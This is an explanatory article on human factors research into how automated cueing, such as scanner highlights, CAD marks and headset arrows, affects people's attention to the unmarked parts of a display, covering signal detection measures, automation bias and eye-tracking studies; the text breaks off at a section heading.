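# How automated cueing reduces attention to the unmarked parts of a display

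## What is automated attention guidance, and what is it said to do to unmarked areas?

Automated attention guidance, also called automated cueing, uses machine-placed marks, or cues, to direct a person's search. Software analyses a scene, estimates where a target might be, and draws a circle, box or arrow there. The person then looks and decides whether the target is there. Baggage scanners can put a red rectangle round a suspected weapon, radiology software marks possible tumours, and a headset can display an arrow pointing to a real object. Since the late 1990s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked whether people who follow these cues give too little attention to whatever the system left unmarked.

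*Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a doctoral dissertation (Warden, 2024), tested that worry in an experiment. Fifty-four participants sat at a 49-inch monitor and searched photographs of open ground strewn with 12, 24 or 37 objects (rocks, logs, and bits of metal and plastic). On each trial, they studied a picture of one object for three seconds and then had to find it in the scene, usually with the help of a cue such as an arrow hovering above it. On about one trial in six, the scene also held an explosive device, such as a pipe bomb or landmine, always within seven inches of the routine target on the screen. Participants were told that finding the device took precedence over finding the routine target, and that the device would be uncued. A participant could therefore follow the arrow, click on the right log, and overlook the landmine beside it. Researchers call the log a cued target,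 the landmine an uncued target, and all the ground without an arrow the uncued area.

A simple model of search, which Warden takes from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, shows why cues help so much. A person who inspects objects one at a time, and stops on finding the target, needs on average

search time = a + tN/2

where N is the number of objects, t is the time to inspect one of them, and a is the time to confirm and make the response. With a cue that is always right, the person inspects one object and the time drops to a + t. If t is a fifth of a second and there are 37 objects, that is 0.2 seconds of inspection instead of 3.7. (Real searches are messier, since some objects catch the eye at once and others never do.) In earlier work with an augmented-reality headset, Warden and colleagues found that perfect cues cut search time by 3.28 seconds on average. But the time saved is the time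 that the person would have spent looking at the other objects, and the landmine is one of the other objects. The benefit and the suspected cost have the same source.

### Four situations

An unmarked target can come about in more than one way, and experiments on cueing differ in which way they test.

| Situation | What the system marks | Where the real target is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct cue | The target | Under the cue |
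| Misplaced cue | A non-target | Elsewhere, unmarked |
| Missing cue | Nothing | Somewhere in the display, unmarked |
| Uncued second target | One target | One under the cue, a different one elsewhere |

Misplaced cues have the longest history of laboratory study. In 1980 the psychologist Michael Posner cued people to the right location on 80% of trials and to the wrong one on the other 20%. Correct cues improved performance and incorrect ones harmed it, and many later experiments have found the same pattern. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in a simulated baggage scanner in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. The scanner sometimes framed a harmless item in red while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the same bag, an error they call a "miscue".

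The landmine beside the log is the uncued second target. Warden gives a civilian example in which a car's display warns the driver about pedestrians and other vehicles, but the system hasn't been trained to detect potholes. A driver who attends to a pedestrian may hit a pothole even though the system worked as designed.

When a cue is misplaced, or marks one target but not a second, it draws the person to one place while something important sits in another. A missing cue leaves no mark to draw attention. If people then overlook more targets than they would without the system, they may be treating the absence of a cue as evidence that nothing is there. That inference is often sound. When a system marks most targets, an unmarked image is less likely to contain one, so it is reasonable to search it somewhat less hard. Attention capture by marks doesn't explain these misses, and a study that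 groups them with misses from misplaced cues can't show which process it measured.

Published reliability figures do not show these distinctions. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe their aid as 75% reliable. It always raised an alert when a bag held a weapon, so the missing cue never arose in their experiment. Its errors were miscues and false alarms (alerts for bags with no weapon). Half of the bags held a weapon. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the aid gave 125 alerts for every 200 bags, and 75 of those alerts, or 60%, pointed at a weapon. Its "No target" message was always right. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail.

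Warden used cues that were right on either 83% or 100% of trials. Those percentages concern the routine target alone. Even the perfectly reliable cues left every explosive device unmarked. The vocabulary shifts too: Warden calls a misplaced cue a false alarm, a term that Chavaillaz and colleagues reserve for bags with no weapon. (A cue in a scene with no target at all is missing from the table because there is nothing for the person to overlook.)

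### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

The usual measures come from signal detection theory, which treats a search as a yes-or-no judgement under uncertainty. Suppose a screener with no automated help sees 100 bags that contain a weapon and 100 that don't. The screener reports a weapon in 80 of the bags that contain one and in 20 of those that don't. The hit rate is 0.80, the 20 weapons the screener didn't report are misses, and the false alarm rate is 0.20.

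Neither rate alone measures skill, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 1.00 by stopping every bag. D-prime combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 0.50 gives 0, 0.80 gives 0.84, and 0.20 gives −0.84. The screener's d-prime is therefore 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7, compared with 0 for a person who guesses.

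Suppose the screener now has an aid that happens to mark none of these 200 bags, and the hit rate falls to 0.66. The false alarm rate helps to show what has changed. If it also falls, from 0.20 to 0.10, d-prime is still about 1.7 (0.41 + 1.28). The screener tells bags with weapons from harmless ones as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence to stop a bag. If the false alarm rate stays at 0.20, d-prime drops to about 1.25, and the screener has become worse at telling the bags apart. The screener misses 34 weapons in both cases, but the explanation differs, and the remedy probably does too.

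This separation is less clean for search than for a simple judgement about a single flash or tone. A screener who stops after examining half the bag has fewer chances to find a gun and fewer chances to mistake a hairdryer for one, so hits and false alarms fall together. To know where people looked, researchers also need a record of their eye movements or search times.

Overall scores can also improve even when people find fewer targets in the uncued area. Suppose a screener working alone finds 80 of 100 weapons. With a system that marks 80 of the weapons, the screener finds 76 of the marked ones and 12 of the 20 unmarked ones, for a total of 88. Whether the cues did any harm depends on how many of those 20 unmarked weapons the screener would have found unaided. If the screener would have found 16, the cues led to four more misses, which the overall gain hides. But if software and people find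 the same items difficult, the screener might have found only 12 unaided, in which case the cues did no harm. A fair comparison measures how often people find the same unmarked targets with and without cues elsewhere in the display.

Misplaced cues can also make yes-or-no answers misleading. In the baggage task, participants who thought that a bag held a weapon had to click on the suspicious item and then press a "Not OK" button. If a bag has a knife in one corner and a red frame around something harmless, a participant who ignores the frame and clicks on the knife presses "Not OK", and so does one who trusts the frame and never sees the knife. Both answers are scored as correct. Chavaillaz and colleagues define compliance, the tendency to go along with the aid when it signals a weapon, as the share of such trials that end in "Not OK", so both participants also count as complying. Only the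 separate score for clicking on the real target distinguishes them, which makes it more informative about what cues do to unmarked areas.

### The claim about uncued areas

The best-known general statement of the worry that automated cueing reduces attention to unmarked areas comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They mainly wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They start by observing that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They then divide the functions a machine can take over into four stages, which roughly follow the steps by which a person perceives, thinks and acts.

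- Information acquisition: the machine senses, sorts, highlights or filters the incoming data.
- Information analysis: it draws inferences from the data, for example by projecting an aircraft's future path.
- Decision selection: it recommends or chooses among courses of action.
- Action implementation: it carries the chosen action out, as a photocopier does when it collates and staples.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An air traffic control system might gather and highlight information almost entirely by itself but leave every decision to the controller.

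Cueing belongs to information acquisition in this scheme. A highlight changes which part of the display stands out, but the raw image stays visible, and the person still has to interpret it and choose what to do. Filtering, which belongs to the same stage, can remove items from view. Cueing is suspected of reducing attention to unmarked areas, which is odd because the landmine is still visible on the screen and nothing prevents the participant from looking at it.

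The boundary is less clear in real products than in the scheme. Software that draws a box round a gun must first infer that the shape is probably a gun, which is a kind of analysis. The baggage aid also displayed "Target" or "No target", which comes close to a verdict on the bag. An intermediate setting drew the red frame round the whole bag, so the screener knew that a weapon might be present but not where. Chavaillaz and colleagues included this setting, which leaves no part of the bag unmarked, partly because they suspected that a frame round one item could lead screeners to miss other threats.

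Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automated cueing can lead operators to pay less attention to uncued areas of a display than they should. They concluded from this that complacency-like effects can arise even when automation only acquires or analyses information and does not make decisions. Their evidence about cueing came from a single experiment with a helmet-mounted display, by Yeh, Wickens and Seagull in 1999, and they left open whether the effects are equally strong at every stage of automation.

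The claim is narrower than the version people often repeat. It is only that cueing can have this effect, so there may be displays and tasks where it has none. It also concerns attention, whereas most experiments count missed targets, and a person can look straight at a target without recognising it. Finally, "than is appropriate" assumes a standard for how much attention the uncued area should get. People with a good cue should look less at the rest of the display, or the cue would save them no time, so finding that they do is weak evidence that they look too little until someone has worked out how much they should look there.

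Later authors tend to state the claim with fewer qualifications. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University, concludes that task-relevant cues cause attention to tunnel towards them and impair the search for uncued targets. (Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible because attention is engaged elsewhere.) The thesis distinguishes these from task-irrelevant cues, which add clutter and may or may not impair performance, depending on the search. If that is right, the impairment comes largely from the cue's usefulness, and designers can't remove it just by making cues fainter.

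### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers need to define complacency by something they can observe, rather than as the smug state of mind it means in everyday speech. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey identified three features shared by existing definitions: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and this has an observable effect on performance, typically that the person misses a system failure or notices it late. Monitoring here includes checking the raw information behind the system's output, which for a cueing system means looking at the display itself.

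These criteria fit some of the four situations better than others. When a cue is missing or misplaced, the system has failed, and a person who checked the display often enough might have caught the failure. The criteria fit the landmine case less well because the automation didn't fail. The cue was correct, the instructions said that the explosive would be uncued, and looking for it was the participant's job from the start. That lapse may be better described as attentional tunnelling, in which a person keeps attention on one place or task for longer than is optimal and so misses events elsewhere. Tunnelling can happen without automation, as when a driver is absorbed in a phone call. A missed target also can't show by itself that the person monitored too little, since the miss is only the last of the three features.

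Automation bias is a related idea. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s to describe people using automated output as a shortcut in place of their own search and checking. It can produce omission errors, in which the person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a screener passes a bag containing a weapon that the scanner didn't mark. It can also produce commission errors, in which the person acts on a wrong prompt, as when the screener pulls out a harmless item that the scanner marked. Some authors, including Warden, use the term only for commission errors. A misplaced cue can lead someone to click wrongly on the marked object and miss a target elsewhere in the same trial, so one paper may count the response as automation bias and another as poorer detection in the uncued area.

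## Do people miss uncued targets when a display marks others?

In the experiment that started this line of research, people missed an uncued target more often when it was near a cued one. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, asked people to search a simulated landscape that sometimes contained a nuclear device, which the display never marked. Participants reported the device on 72% of trials when it was near an unmarked soldier, but on only 53% when it was near a marked tank. The journal article on which Parasuraman and colleagues based their warning followed in 1999.

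Later experiments, many also involving the psychologist Christopher Wickens, mostly had similar results. But the evidence is weaker than it might seem from the number of papers, because several test what happens when a cue is wrong, which is a different problem, and the most recent experiments with an important uncued target found only a trend.

### An important target that the display never marks

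The 1998 experiment was part of a US Army project on helmet-mounted displays, which show symbols on a visor or eyepiece. A soldier can read the symbols without looking down or refocusing, but they lie over the scene the soldier is searching. Yeh and colleagues wanted to know when these displays help soldiers and when they hinder them.

The sixteen participants were eight army personnel and eight civilian students or staff at the University of Illinois. Each sat in the middle of a room about ten feet square, with hilly terrain displayed on the walls to the left, in front and to the right. Participants wore head-tracking glasses rather than a real headset, and the system drew green symbols over a 60-degree window of the scene. They could still see terrain outside that window.

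Most trials contained a single target: a tank, a soldier or a land mine. Land mines were routine targets here, unlike in Warden's experiment. Tanks were always cued, soldiers were never cued, and mines were cued half of the time. The cue began as an arrow pointing towards the target and turned into a reticle, a small aiming mark, once the target came into view. It only ever indicated real targets. While searching, participants watched a bar on the display and pressed a button whenever it grew past a marker, supposedly to jam an enemy's radar.

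On one trial in ten, a nuclear device appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device contrasted more strongly with the background than the other targets did, and the instructions gave it priority over them.

The design is useful because the device was never cued, so participants had no reason to take a missing cue as a sign that no device was there. There were no false cues, so they can't explain the misses either. Participants also had three possibilities to keep in mind with or without a cue: a tank, a mine or a device when there was an arrow, and a soldier, a mine or a device when there wasn't. The two kinds of device trial were meant to differ only in whether the display was marking something else.

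Participants reported 53% of the devices rather than 72%, so the share they missed rose from 28% to 47%. If cueing had no effect, a gap this large would turn up by chance in about two such experiments in a thousand.

Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, but they found nearly all of the mines either way. So cueing saved seconds on routine targets, while participants reported fewer of the important ones. Army and civilian participants showed the same pattern. Performance on the radar task didn't change with cueing, so participants were apparently not finding tanks at the expense of that task, although Yeh and colleagues note that the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

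Even with no cue in the scene, participants failed to report 28% of the devices, although the device was the most visible and most important target. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to people being better at finding what they expect to see, whatever its priority. This evidence suggests that rarity alone accounts for a good part of the misses, and that cueing adds to them.

### Did attention narrow, or did the tank get there first?

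Yeh and colleagues call the drop cognitive tunnelling, another name for attentional tunnelling. In their account, the cue drew attention to the tank and away from the device.

A simpler explanation may be that participants could report only one object per trial. Reporting the tank ended the search, so the device counted as missed even if they would have noticed it a second later. Any cue that helps people find the tank quickly leaves them less time to notice the device, whether or not the cue narrows their attention.

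A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that participants report whichever object they come across first, and that the chance of coming across each one stays constant from moment to moment. Then

share of devices reported = d / (d + r)

where d is the rate at which people come across the device and r is the rate for the routine target beside it. Beside a soldier the share was 0.72, which makes d about 2.6 times r. Beside a tank it was 0.53, which makes d about 1.1 times r. If d was the same in both cases, then r must have been about 2.3 times as high for the cued tank as for the uncued soldier.

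That speed-up isn't extreme, given that detection times in the experiment ranged from about 5 to 15 seconds and cues shortened them greatly. A race between the two objects could therefore explain much or perhaps all of the drop, even if people spread their attention as widely as before.

When participants found the device, they found it faster beside a cued tank than beside an uncued soldier. This is consistent with a race, because on tank trials a participant who was slow to notice the device had usually reported the tank already. But the arrow also turned people's heads towards the tank, and the device was never more than 15 degrees from it, so the cue may have helped some participants find the device sooner. If so, the cue had two opposite effects, and the 19-point gap is their net effect.

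Even so, the misses weren't harmless. Participants had been told that the device took priority, so anyone who took the instructions literally would have looked around for it before reporting the tank. People didn't do that often enough to find every device, and they reported fewer devices when a cue had led them to something else. Whether they should have looked around on every trial, when the device was there on only one in ten, is a separate question. The explanation for the misses remains uncertain. An experiment that let people go on searching after their first report would help to settle it, because they would soon find most of the remaining devices if the cause were a pure race, but would still miss many if it were tunnelling.

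The comparison is also confounded, because all the tanks were cued, none of the soldiers were, and the two differ in size and shape. If tanks are easier to spot than soldiers, people would notice them before the device more often even without an arrow. Mines would have provided a cleaner test, since half were cued and half weren't, but the device never appeared beside one. Yeh and colleagues were aware of this problem and used only mines to measure the benefit of cueing, but the confound remains in their measure of whether cueing makes people miss the device.

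### Does the type of display matter?

Half the participants saw a reticle that sat on the target and stayed there as they moved their heads. Yeh and colleagues call this a world-referenced display. The other half had a screen-referenced display, on which the reticle stayed at a fixed spot and showed only that the target was somewhere in view.

To explain how tunnelling might work, Warden draws on the theory of attentional scaling, which holds that people can spread their attention over a wide area or concentrate it on a small one. If a precise cue makes people concentrate their attention, the reticle on the target should have led to more missed devices than the vaguer cue.

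Instead, participants with the world-referenced display found somewhat more of the devices. Beside tanks, the trend could easily have been chance (p = .35). The difference was statistically reliable only beside soldiers (p = .05), where there was no reticle, so the reticle's precision can't explain the benefit. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the other symbols helped. In the world-referenced version, a compass scale lay along the true horizon and moved with it, which may have helped people treat the display and the landscape as a single scene.

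With that version, though, participants were slower to report a target's compass bearing, partly because the scale disappeared from view when they looked down. They were also less accurate at telling friendly tanks and soldiers from enemy ones, and the army participants took about 0.6 seconds longer to do it.

With only eight people in each group, the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest effect of precision. It doesn't support the idea that precise cues cause more tunnelling, but it doesn't rule it out.

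Findings on aircraft displays are also hard to reconcile. Yeh and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Wickens and Long, in which head-up displays (symbols projected into a pilot's forward view) made unexpected events harder to detect, but aligning the symbols with the outside world removed that effect. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites a later meta-analysis, which found that aligned symbols had particular benefits but also a particular disadvantage for outside events that the display didn't depict, a category that includes uncued targets.

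A hand-held display avoids covering the scene, but the user has to look up and down. The 1999 journal article added a comparison between a headset and a hand-held display, and reported that detection of the unexpected target suffered less with the hand-held display. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, later compared the two types of display in two more experiments. When the display was sparse, the headset helped people to find cued targets, whether or not the cue was precise. It gave them no advantage with uncued targets, but this null result shouldn't count as evidence that the headset made people miss more of them.

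The second experiment used a display crowded with information. When the headset showed data that the task didn't require, people were worse at detecting targets than with the hand-held display, and this disadvantage grew as they had more data to inspect.

Clutter could also explain missed targets, since it can hide a target even from someone whose attention is spread widely. But it probably explains little of the 1998 result. The compass scale and the radar bar were on the display whether or not there was a cue, so a cued trial added only an arrow or a reticle. Those lines might occasionally cover a device, but it's hard to see how they could cover nearly one in five.

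### What happens when people rely on the cue less?

If people miss uncued targets because they rely on the cue, they should miss fewer when the cue is less reliable. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) asked sixteen military personnel to find camouflaged targets in terrain, and varied the reliability of the cues and the amount of detail in the scene. Half of the participants steered through the terrain themselves. In their 2001 journal article on cue reliability, they reported that less reliable cues helped less with the targets they marked, but also drew less attention away from the unexpected target.

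This counts against clutter as the main explanation. An arrow covers the same amount of the scene whether or not people trust it, so the smaller effect on uncued targets must come from a change in how people used the arrow.

The result is less useful for choosing between tunnelling and a race, because both accounts predict fewer misses in the uncued area when the cue is less reliable. People who doubt a cue may keep their attention spread more widely. They may also take longer to check the marked object before they respond, which gives them more time to notice the device.

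Improving the cues makes people faster at finding the targets that the system can recognise, but the same improvement may make them worse at finding the ones it can't. Designers may therefore need to add more protection against people missing unmarked devices to a system that marks tanks perfectly than to one that marks them badly.

### A weaker result in newer experiments

More than 25 years after the first experiment, Warden used the same basic design in a dissertation partly supervised by Wickens. All three of its experiments paired a routine target with a less expected priority target that was never cued. The first was the desktop search for explosives. The second used an augmented-reality headset, which adds virtual marks to the wearer's view of the real surroundings. The third used virtual reality and a dynamic search instead of a fixed scene. The search area and realism increased with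 each experiment.

Cues improved search in all three experiments. Combining two cues, one for the target's general direction and one for its exact position, helped most with the augmented-reality headset. The headset's small field of view often left the target out of sight, so people first needed to know which way to turn.

When a cue marked the wrong object in these experiments, participants tended to follow it, and having two cues made this slightly more common. There was weaker evidence that cueing made them miss the uncued priority target. Warden describes this evidence as a trend suggesting attentional tunnelling, and examines tunnelling in exploratory analyses that compare the experiments.

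A trend doesn't show that the effect is zero, because a real increase of several percentage points in missed explosives can easily fall short of statistical significance, particularly when each participant sees few of them. But it also doesn't confirm the large effect found in 1998. An exploratory analysis deserves less weight than a planned test, because a researcher who examines data in several ways has more chances to find a suggestive pattern.

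Several things could explain the difference. In Warden's desktop experiment, the explosive appeared more often than the nuclear device had, so people had more reason to expect it. They also knew in advance that it would never have a cue. The confound between tanks and soldiers may have exaggerated the original effect. The original experiment also had only sixteen participants, and small experiments that produce a striking result tend to overestimate its size. It would take a direct replication to show which reason matters most.

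The 19-point drop is therefore best read as the result of one demanding task with a rare target and a rule that allowed only one report. It shouldn't be used to estimate how many unmarked hazards a driver or radiologist will miss.

### When the cue is on the wrong object

Conejo (1998), in *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, studied misplaced cues with eighteen pilots in a flight simulator. Wickens, Conejo and Gempler (1999) also studied unreliable cues for pilots.

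Before each flight, the pilot read a description of a target, such as a particular hill or building, and had ten seconds to study a map. The pilot then flew towards the target for about three minutes with a moving map alongside, and said "fire" when certain of the target or "abort" when certain it wasn't there. The map highlighted the target in red on some flights and a similar object nearby on others. Pilots were told that some highlights would be wrong, but not how many, and they received no feedback on their answers.

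Conejo describes the highlighting as 60% valid, but that figure counts flights with no highlight as valid. The design contained 60 versions of the flights, spread over three groups of pilots. Twenty had no highlight, 16 had a correct one and 24 had a wrong one, so when the map highlighted something, it was right only 40% of the time. In 16 of the 24 versions with a wrong highlight, the real target wasn't in the scene, so pilots had no target to overlook. Only the other eight versions highlighted one object while the real target was somewhere else in view.

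Correct highlights gave no statistically significant benefit. Pilots scored from 0 to 3 on each flight, depending on whether they chose correctly and how confident they were. They averaged 2.63 with a correct highlight and 2.32 with none, a difference that could well be chance (p = .14). They also weren't faster, first announcing a target after about 51 seconds with a correct highlight and 49 seconds without one.

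Wrong highlights, by contrast, clearly reduced their scores. Conejo had asked about confidence in order to find out why this might happen. Pilots who followed a wrong highlight because they doubted their own memory should have made more errors and also felt less sure of their answers. Pilots who trusted the map too much should have made more errors but felt just as sure. Accuracy fell and confidence didn't fall significantly, which fits the second explanation better. (It isn't conclusive, since a choice between only "high" and "low" confidence is a crude measure.)

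As a remedy, Conejo also highlighted the last landmark before the target on some flights, and this second highlight was always right. A pilot who checked the target against the landmark might have noticed that the highlighted hill was in the wrong place, but the second highlight generally didn't reduce the effect of a wrong target highlight on performance. Most pilots still said the highlighting had helped them, though their scores showed little benefit.

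This is weaker evidence about attention to unmarked areas than it might seem, because the wrongly highlighted object resembled the target and was close to it. A pilot could have looked at both hills and chosen the highlighted one because the map seemed more likely to be right, which would be an error of judgement rather than search. That can't explain the misses beside the cued tank, since nobody could mistake the tank for a nuclear device.

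Conejo's pilots had a warning, but a person who has seen only correct cues has no particular reason to doubt the next one. The first wrong cue may therefore mislead people more than later ones do. Merlo, Wickens and Yeh studied that first failure in 1999. Experiments that average over many wrong cues can't isolate its effect, because most of the trials come after participants have had a chance to learn that the system makes mistakes.

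### Better cues are harder to ignore

Warden and colleagues asked whether the most helpful kind of cue is also the most dangerous when it is wrong. Fifty-six people wore an augmented-reality headset and searched a room containing 48 objects for one they had just seen. They searched with no help or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a minimap showing the room from above with the object highlighted, or an icon showing what the object looked like but not where it was. The cues were always right for one group and indicated the wrong object on 17% of trials for the other.

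The three cues leave a person with different amounts of searching to do. Using the model of search introduced earlier, where t is the time to inspect an object and N is the number of objects, Warden and colleagues predict these search times:

- Arrow: a + t
- Minimap: a + t + the time it takes to translate the overhead view into the view ahead
- Icon: a′ + t(N − x)/2

In the last of these, x is the number of objects the person can dismiss at once because they are the wrong colour or size. The constants a and a′ cover the time needed to confirm the object and respond. They differ because a person with the icon can compare the object with a picture, while the others rely on memory.

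An earlier experiment by the same group, with cues that were always right, fits these predictions. The arrow saved 5 seconds, the minimap 4 and the icon 1. In another calculation from the group's earlier work, a perfect cue cut search time from 10 seconds to 5. Confirming the object and responding took about 4.6 of those 5 seconds, so the cue had removed nearly all of the searching.

With imperfect cues, the arrow and the minimap were again more effective than the icon. But the most effective cue also led to the strongest automation bias, meaning that when it was wrong, people more often followed it without examining the scene carefully. Warden and colleagues had expected this partly because of an earlier study with soldiers, in which cues were right 85% of the time. In that study, an arrow in a headset helped more than a hand-held display when it was right, but did more harm when it marked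 something that wasn't a target.

The equations give a possible reason why this might happen even if all three cues are equally believable. A person following the arrow goes straight to one object without passing the others, while a person with the icon has to look at many objects on the way and may come across the right one by accident. On this view, the arrow is risky because of how much searching it saves, not because of how real or compelling it looks. Warden and colleagues put more emphasis on the idea that people are inclined to depend on a cue that seems to be part of the world. Comparing the arrow with the minimap is the best way to separate these two explanations, since both cues point to a single location and neither shows what the object looks like.

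Conejo's results show a similar trade-off. Correct highlights seemed to help most with man-made targets, which were small and easy to confuse with nearby objects. Wrong highlights also hurt performance most for these targets when the real target was still in the scene. People presumably rely on a cue most when the search is difficult, and so are least likely to notice on their own that it is wrong.

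Experience may correct this to some extent. Warden and colleagues note that people trust automation less as its reliability falls, although they respond more strongly to false alarms than to misses. That difference matters because uncued targets are misses. A person who inspects a marked object and finds a harmless log knows that the system has made a mistake, but someone who walks past an unmarked explosive usually doesn't find out that the system missed it.

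## Do people look less at unmarked areas, or look and fail to see?

You can't tell from a missed target where the person was looking. Someone who overlooks a landmine beside a log may never have looked at it, or may have looked straight at it and taken it for a rock. A reminder to search the unmarked ground would help in the first case but do little in the second. Asking people where they looked is unreliable, because they remember it poorly. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. Their clicks were no more accurate than their guesses about where someone else would have looked.

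Researchers record eye movements to learn whether people looked at the targets they missed. When people search a still picture, their eyes jump about four times a second and rest on one spot between jumps, and each rest is called a fixation. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used fixations to sort the misses clinicians made when searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, which are small spots that can be cancer.

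| Kind of miss | What the eyes do | Share of misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search error | Never land on the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition error | Rest on it briefly, then move on | About 25% |
| Decision error | Rest on it for a long time, or return to it | About 45% |

The last two errors are distinguished by how long the clinician looks at the nodule, on the assumption that a clinician who moves on quickly hasn't noticed anything, while one who lingers has noticed the nodule and judged it harmless. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the cut-offs. A fixation counted as being on the nodule if it fell within 2.8 degrees of it, about three centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. A miss was a recognition error if the clinician looked for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if they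 looked for longer.

### What gaze can and can't reveal

Counting search errors can mislead, even though they seem the easiest to identify. People often spot a target out of the corner of the eye and then look at it before they respond, so nearly every target they find gets a fixation. If cues made people worse at spotting unmarked targets peripherally, they would fixate fewer of those targets, even if they otherwise moved their eyes around the display as before. Fixations on unmarked non-targets are better evidence of how thoroughly someone searched, because they don't result from having found a target. People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes, which is called covert attention, and an eye tracker doesn't record those shifts.

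In a recognition error, a short fixation shows that the person moved on, but not that they saw nothing. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which an unexpected object appeared while people were busy with another task. Those who said they had noticed nothing unusual still did better than chance at saying whether the object had been on the left or the right. Some of them had apparently seen something but weren't confident enough to report it. People may also see an object and then forget it. In a driving simulator, drivers sometimes failed to report a motorcycle they had fixated, and these failures were related to the number of head movements they made between looking at it and reporting.

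The cut-off between recognition and decision errors is partly arbitrary. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a study of people checking aircraft engine blades, gives 600 to 1,000 milliseconds as the common range. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of searches with several targets, notes that any single cut-off may misclassify misses, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

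Still, readers sometimes look at a target for much longer than a glance and miss it. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, cites a study in which readers looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed. When they fixated a missed nodule at all, they looked at it for 3.1 seconds on average.

Decision errors matter for cueing because people may take a missing mark as evidence that an object is harmless. A screener who wonders about an odd shape but passes the bag because the shape is unmarked has still paid close attention to that area. An eye tracker would show the long look but not the reason for the decision.

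### Searching for a T with simulated CAD

In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) recorded eye movements to find out what happens to unmarked targets. CAD software marks possible abnormalities on medical images. In two experiments, 47 people with no radiology training searched for a letter T among Ls on visual noise, a cloudy grey texture a little like an X-ray. Some had a simulated CAD system that marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls, and the others searched without one.

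In the first experiment, the letters were hard to find. Observers with CAD found 97% of the marked Ts but only 56% of the unmarked ones, while observers without CAD found 81%. Because three-quarters of the Ts were marked, observers with CAD still found more overall, about 87% (0.75 × 97 + 0.25 × 56).

The unmarked Ts were equivalent to the ones that the other observers searched for without help, so the marks caused the 25-point gap. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of missing marks from that of misplaced ones, because an unmarked T could appear in the same display as a marked L.

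Observers with CAD were more likely than those without it to never fixate an unmarked T. Both groups spent as long searching in total, so early quitting doesn't explain these misses, though it does explain misses in some other experiments. Observers with CAD presumably spent more of their time on marked letters, including the marked Ls that they had to check and reject.

Drew and colleagues also estimated how much of the display observers looked at, with and without CAD. They had to assume a size for the useful field of view, the area around a fixation within which a person can recognise the target, and they tried two sizes. Coverage is the share of the display that falls inside at least one circle of the assumed size drawn around a fixation. With the smaller size, observers with CAD covered 40.5% of the display and observers without it covered 42.4%. With the larger size, the difference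 disappeared.

Even the two-point difference in coverage is far too small to account for the misses. If hits had fallen in proportion to coverage, observers with CAD would have found about 77% of the unmarked Ts (81 × 40.5/42.4) rather than 56%. They seem to have searched about the same area as observers without CAD but missed more of the unmarked Ts in it.

That conclusion depends on the size of the circles, for which nobody has a reliable figure. For lung nodules, Wu and Wolfe cite one study in which the most effective field had a radius of 3.5 degrees, and another in which detection fell by half at 5 degrees from fixation. A circle with a 5-degree radius has about twice the area of one with a 3.5-degree radius.

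Wu and Wolfe consider it safer to compare coverage between two conditions than to trust the figure for either one, unless the useful field differs between them. With cueing, it could well differ. If marks narrow people's attention, the useful field shrinks, and measuring coverage with circles of the same size in both conditions will hide a real loss.

Coverage also gives every part of an image equal weight, but where a person looks can matter much more than how much of the image they look at. Wu and Wolfe report a study in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue in CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images), but the part they searched contained 75% of the nodules.

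The second experiment by Drew and colleagues gave almost the opposite result. The letters were easy to find but hard to identify, so the marks mainly helped observers decide whether a letter was a T. Observers with CAD again looked at less of the display, but they weren't reliably worse at detecting unmarked Ts.

The most likely explanation is that marks cause misses when people need help finding things. A letter that stands out attracts the eye with or without a mark, so an observer can skip much of the background without skipping any letters. When the letters are faint, people may never look at an unmarked one. Alternatively, observers may have relied less on the marks in the second experiment, since CAD didn't improve their performance there. The lack of an increase in misses is also a null result from about two dozen people, so a modest increase could have gone undetected.

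Search errors may not explain most missed tumours. Even without automation, finding one target makes people more likely to miss a second in the same image, and the kind of error behind these misses varies with the task. When untrained people searched for faint Ts among Ls, search errors were the largest group of second-target misses, at 38%. In a chest X-ray study that Wu and Wolfe cite, very few were search errors, 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors.

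### Passing over things in plain view

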